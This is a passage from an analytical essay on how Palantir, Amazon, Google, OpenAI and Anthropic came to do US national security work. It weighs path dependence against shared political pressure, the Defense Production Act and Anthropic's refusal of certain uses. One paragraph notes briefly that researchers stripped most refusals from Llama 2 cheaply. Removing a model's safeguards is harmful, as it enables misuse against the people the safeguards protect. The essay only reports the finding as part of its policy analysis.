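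The regulations let a supplier refuse a priority order in some cases, two of which matter for AI. The supplier may refuse if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for a product or service it does not provide.

If an agency orders a lab's existing model on the lab's usual terms, the lab would probably have to deliver it, ahead of commercial customers if necessary. If the agency demands the model without limits on its use, the lab can reply that the limits are part of its regular terms. If the agency demands a new version trained to refuse less, the lab can reply that it does not sell one. No court has decided whether either reply would work.

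Earlier cooperation weakens both replies. Anthropic had already given national security users looser terms than its other customers, so a court would have to decide which terms were its regular ones. It had also trained Claude Gov specifically for national security users, which makes it harder to argue that retraining a model for the government is a service it does not perform. OpenAI's agreement to refine models for national security creates the same difficulty. Small first steps could therefore change a company's legal position as well as its finances, although nobody has tested this either.

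The Act is also poorly suited to making a lab stop work. It exists to get things produced, so to pause research on encryption the government would need another legal basis or indirect pressure. jhallard notes that the government could press chip suppliers and electricity companies to favour labs that cooperate.

### Why making a lab work differs from taking its goods

A steel mill under government orders makes the same steel as before. The government can specify exactly what it wants, and an inspector can check the steel. AI models, and the work of improving them, are harder to specify and check.

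A government can copy an existing model more easily than it can take steel, because a model is a file and the lab keeps the original. The government may not need an order, because the copies of Claude on military networks kept working after the Pentagon banned Anthropic, and the military reportedly used them in the war with Iran.

Improving a model takes people, and the government cannot order them to stay. jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier lab and disclaims any legal analysis, imagines the government making increasing demands of a lab. Officials first get an existing model, which falls behind the best models within a few months. They then demand the newest one, find that its refusals come from its training, and order a version without the refusals. The lab delivers, but slowly. Staff stop working late and write more memos to protect themselves, a few senior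 researchers leave, and investors begin to price in the political risk. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

The scenario is invented, and its weakest step is the demand for a version that refuses less. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish showed in 2023 that they could remove most refusals from an open model, Llama 2, for under $200. An agency that held a lab's model file could probably do something similar with its own staff or another contractor, though the result might be less reliable. The argument is strong for building the next model, which depends much more on the lab's people. These researchers are scarce, many are already rich, and California does not enforce noncompete agreements.

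The closest legal precedent is Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI, which ended before the court ruled on Apple's objections. In February a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple estimated that the job would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It argued that the government could not conscript its engineers, and that forcing it to write code violated its freedom of speech. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case in March. Apple's product worked without the government's business, and its customers valued its refusal. A lab with security-cleared staff, a special government model and an agency already using that model would find it harder to argue that the work was foreign to its business.

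## Does path dependence explain the cases?

Palantir, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic came to work for national security agencies from very different starting points. If path dependence explains how they became involved, their histories should pass the four tests in the table below.

| Company | Was the first step small or accidental? | Did it make the next step more attractive? | Did its start predict where it ended up? | Did leaving get harder? |
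|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | No. It wanted intelligence agencies as its first customers | Yes. Use in one unit created demand in others | Yes | Yes for its customers. Palantir has never tried to leave |
| Amazon | No. It won a CIA contract worth up to $600 million | Yes. It had a customer waiting for its next classified region | Partly. It has the largest share of the Pentagon's shared cloud contract but lost its exclusive position | Yes for single offices. Amazon has never tried to leave |
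| Google | Small, but its sales team expected much more | Yes, until it left | No. It left and came back | Leaving was cheap in 2018. Nobody has tested it since |
| OpenAI | Small | Partly. By 2026 it had a contract to amend | No. It went from a ban on military use to classified work | Nobody has tested it |
| Anthropic | No. It chose to serve intelligence users | Yes. One round of vetting helped with several agencies | No. It entered early, and the Pentagon excluded it | It lost little contract revenue but faced heavy sanctions |

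In all five cases, the first step made the next one more attractive, at least in part. This is the easiest test to pass, because almost any supplier learns something useful from its first contract.

The histories give much less support to the idea that the first step was small or accidental. Only OpenAI's start looks like drift, and even OpenAI chose to delete its whole ban on military use. Managers at most of these companies could see where the first contract might lead, and Google's sales team wanted Project Maven for that reason. This is evidence against drift but not against path dependence, because a company that takes a small contract to reach a larger one is relying on the first to improve its chances of getting the second.

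The evidence on leaving comes mostly from customers. The Army took almost four and a half years to choose a replacement for its own intelligence system, while the Pentagon removed Claude in seven months but kept Maven and the cloud it runs on. The difference probably reflects how much other people have built on each product. Path dependence is therefore stronger for Palantir and Amazon, whose products host other companies' tools, than for the labs, because those tools can switch to a different model.

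In *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, an essay published on Schneier on Security the week after the ban, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the top models perform about equally well, that users prefer the best one to its rivals only about six times in ten, and that the Pentagon and Anthropic could simply part ways. But if the models are that close, a difference in quality cannot explain why the removal took seven months, so Schneier and Sanders must be understating how hard it is to change supplier.

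### What each company had at stake

Palantir depends on governments far more than the others do, with 54% of its revenue coming from them in 2025. That dependence is falling, even as the agencies come to rely more on Maven. In the third quarter of 2026, Palantir's US commercial sales overtook its US government sales for the first time, as total revenue nearly doubled to $2.31 billion (Dina, 2026, *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*).

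Anthropic told investors that government agency contracts bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). That figure may leave out sales through partners such as Palantir. By contrast, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, described strong relationships with US agencies as critical to its business. A lab inside such a group has more to lose in a dispute with the Pentagon than its own contracts.

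For the other three companies, contract sums roughly indicate dependence on government revenue. The Pentagon has committed $564 million to Amazon under its shared cloud contract in under four years, and it committed about $2 million to OpenAI at the start of their prototype agreement. Google's agreement, like Anthropic's, was worth at most $200 million, which is tiny compared with either company's other business. Yet Google accepted the Pentagon's terms and Anthropic refused them, so dependence on government revenue cannot explain what the labs did.

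A company that leaves government work loses the contracts and whatever it built to serve them, and both losses grow as the relationship deepens. The government may also punish the company, and that punishment need not depend on the company's earlier steps. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions. Export controls can apply to a company that has never sold anything to the armed forces, so turning down military work would not have protected Anthropic from them.

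The Pentagon's sanctions were more closely tied to Anthropic's history. Officials were angry about limits in a product they already relied on, and would have had little reason to sanction a company whose model they had never used. Taking the work exposed Anthropic to the Pentagon's demand, even though the contract brought in little money.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The warning is weak evidence of actual harm, because companies list every danger they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic's list ran to about 94 pages. The company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a blogger's close reading of the filing.

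### Pressure on every company at once

Rivalry with China, war and a new administration affected all the labs at about the same time, whatever they had done before, and could explain why their terms converged. The timing is consistent with this explanation. Hegseth told officials in January 2026 to put the "any lawful use" term in every AI contract, and by the end of April xAI, OpenAI and Google had each accepted a version of it.

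In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) describes commercial AI companies moving into defence in many countries besides the United States. She names Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a major cause, because the war showed how useful commercial technology could be in battle. By some estimates, venture-backed American and European defence start-ups raised $7.7 billion in the first ten months of 2025, more than double the total for 2024.

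Google returned to Pentagon work and OpenAI dropped its ban under President Biden, so a change of president can explain only part of the change. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists traces it over two decades and under both parties. It quotes Frank Kendall, who spent decades at the Pentagon under Republican and Democratic presidents: "When technology provides an advantage in warfare, it's adopted."

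David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, similarly told Fortune (2026) at the time of the export restrictions that anyone betting on companies that build something so powerful should have expected the government to intervene. On this view, the government gets involved because of a lab's capabilities, and the lab's contracts matter little. The talks about encryption support this view because they concerned what the labs' models could do.

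But the companies also helped create the pressure. The nine AI firms the Bulletin studied and their employees gave about 60% more in 2024 than in 2022 to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy. Some of the increase may reflect the presidential election. Even so, firms with military business can press for rules that bring them more of it, and Pierson expected path dependence to work through politics in this way.

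Silicon Valley's history fits a mix of the two explanations. Fairchild Semiconductor, founded in 1957, made chips under defence contracts, and defence work built much of the early industry. In the 1990s newer companies turned to consumers, while established contractors such as Lockheed Martin kept their federal work. Companies with a defence history tended to stay with it, but the industry changed direction because new companies without one entered. The frontier labs are also newcomers, but they have moved towards the Pentagon.

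### Competition for revenue and capital

The Bulletin found that the Pentagon earmarked more than $5.8 billion for nine AI companies in one fiscal year. But The Bulletin included some of them only because they own a large stake in a company with an award from the Pentagon's AI office, so much of the money may be for cloud services and other products.

The sums are tiny beside a frontier lab's need for capital. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and the full $200 million of its prototype agreement would have covered 0.025% of that. PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies for investors, calculated that Anthropic needs revenue of between $345 billion and $450 billion in 2030 to justify its $965 billion valuation. No plausible Pentagon contract for language models would supply much of that revenue.

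A lab might still want the government's goodwill. Bego argues that governments that consider AI strategic may feel pressure to prop up the market if investors lose patience, and that the biggest spenders are already seeking government contracts and support. Losing that goodwill could also put off investors. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026), Anthropic told investors that adverse government measures could harm its standing with them and with customers, partners and employees.

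Commercial interest can also favour refusal. Schneier and Sanders call Amodei's stance "primarily posturing" and think a reputation as the trustworthy supplier may be worth more to Anthropic than the contracts it lost. If they are right, the same motive led OpenAI to sign and Anthropic to refuse, so it cannot explain why the two companies chose differently.

### Changed beliefs

Some leaders, such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, changed their minds about military work, or at least their public positions. Staff opposition at Google shrank too, though layoffs and dismissals could explain much of that without anyone changing their opinion.

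The Bulletin attributes Silicon Valley's earlier distrust of the government to the wars in Vietnam and Iraq and to Snowden's revelations in 2013. If events can create distrust, the war in Ukraine and competition with China could reduce it. But beliefs and incentives changed together. Google's cloud business already had approval for classified data by the time the company's leaders announced their new view, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether belief or business interest drove the change.

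Beliefs best explain Anthropic's case. It faced the same pressure as the other labs and had more classified experience than any of them, yet it refused to allow two uses. Schneier and Sanders point out that Amodei supports using AI to give democracies military superiority. That belief explains why Anthropic sought intelligence customers early, and his worries about surveillance and unreliable weapons explain why it refused those two uses.

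Anthropic's legal form may have helped it refuse. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation that must balance stockholders' financial interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. This gives its directors legal cover for an expensive refusal but does not require one.

### The hardest facts for each explanation

Path dependence is least able to explain why the labs' agreements are so similar. OpenAI and Google had both dropped earlier restrictions on military work, while xAI had little history with the armed forces. Yet within about nine weeks in early 2026, all three agreed to let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks for lawful purposes. Google's return to military work after leaving Project Maven is especially hard to explain this way.

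Path dependence could plausibly explain what happened after July 2025. By then the Pentagon had given all of these labs, and Anthropic, the same kind of prototype agreement, and later events could have followed from that shared step. If so, what the labs did before 2025 mattered little, and something else would have to explain why they all took the agreement.

The rival explanations do not easily explain the order in which the Pentagon approached suppliers. The labs it added to its classified networks between February and April 2026 were the three other companies with prototype agreements. China and the war with Iran were just as pressing for Meta, which also builds large models, but Meta had no such agreement and was not among the eight companies that signed in May.

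The simplest explanation is that the Pentagon chose these labs in 2025 because they had the best models, and would have approached them in 2026 even without the 2025 agreements. Other cases show that a prototype agreement was not essential. Claude reached classified networks through Palantir in 2024, before Anthropic had such an agreement, and Reflection won a place in May 2026 before it had released a model. But an existing agreement probably saved time.

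On balance, shared pressure best explains why the labs moved towards the Pentagon. Their earlier contracts help explain which labs moved first and how quickly they could sign. Neither explains Anthropic's refusal, which depended more on what its leaders believed.

### Few cases and secret contracts

Five companies are too few to settle the question, especially because their histories affected one another. Anthropic reached classified users through Palantir and Amazon, and its expulsion changed the risks Google faced when it signed. In Pierson's example, by contrast, a draw from one urn has no effect on another.

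These companies are also well known partly because they became important suppliers. Suppose 100 companies accepted a pilot contract and five went on to do a lot of military business. A study of only those five would make it look as though pilots usually lead to deeper work. A fair test would follow every company In-Q-Tel has backed, for example, including those that tried government work and gave it up.

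Even the basic comparison is uncertain because outsiders have not seen the labs' full contracts. If they showed that the Pentagon had given another lab limits it refused to give Anthropic, the agreements would look less alike, and the labs' earlier dealings with the Pentagon might explain the difference.

Secrecy also hides how much the labs and the military have built on classified networks, which largely determines how hard it would be to leave. A lab that privately refused a request would look the same from outside as one that never received a request. There is also no public example of a leading lab that declined a prototype agreement in 2025, so nobody can say whether such a lab would have been freer to refuse the Pentagon's terms a few months later.
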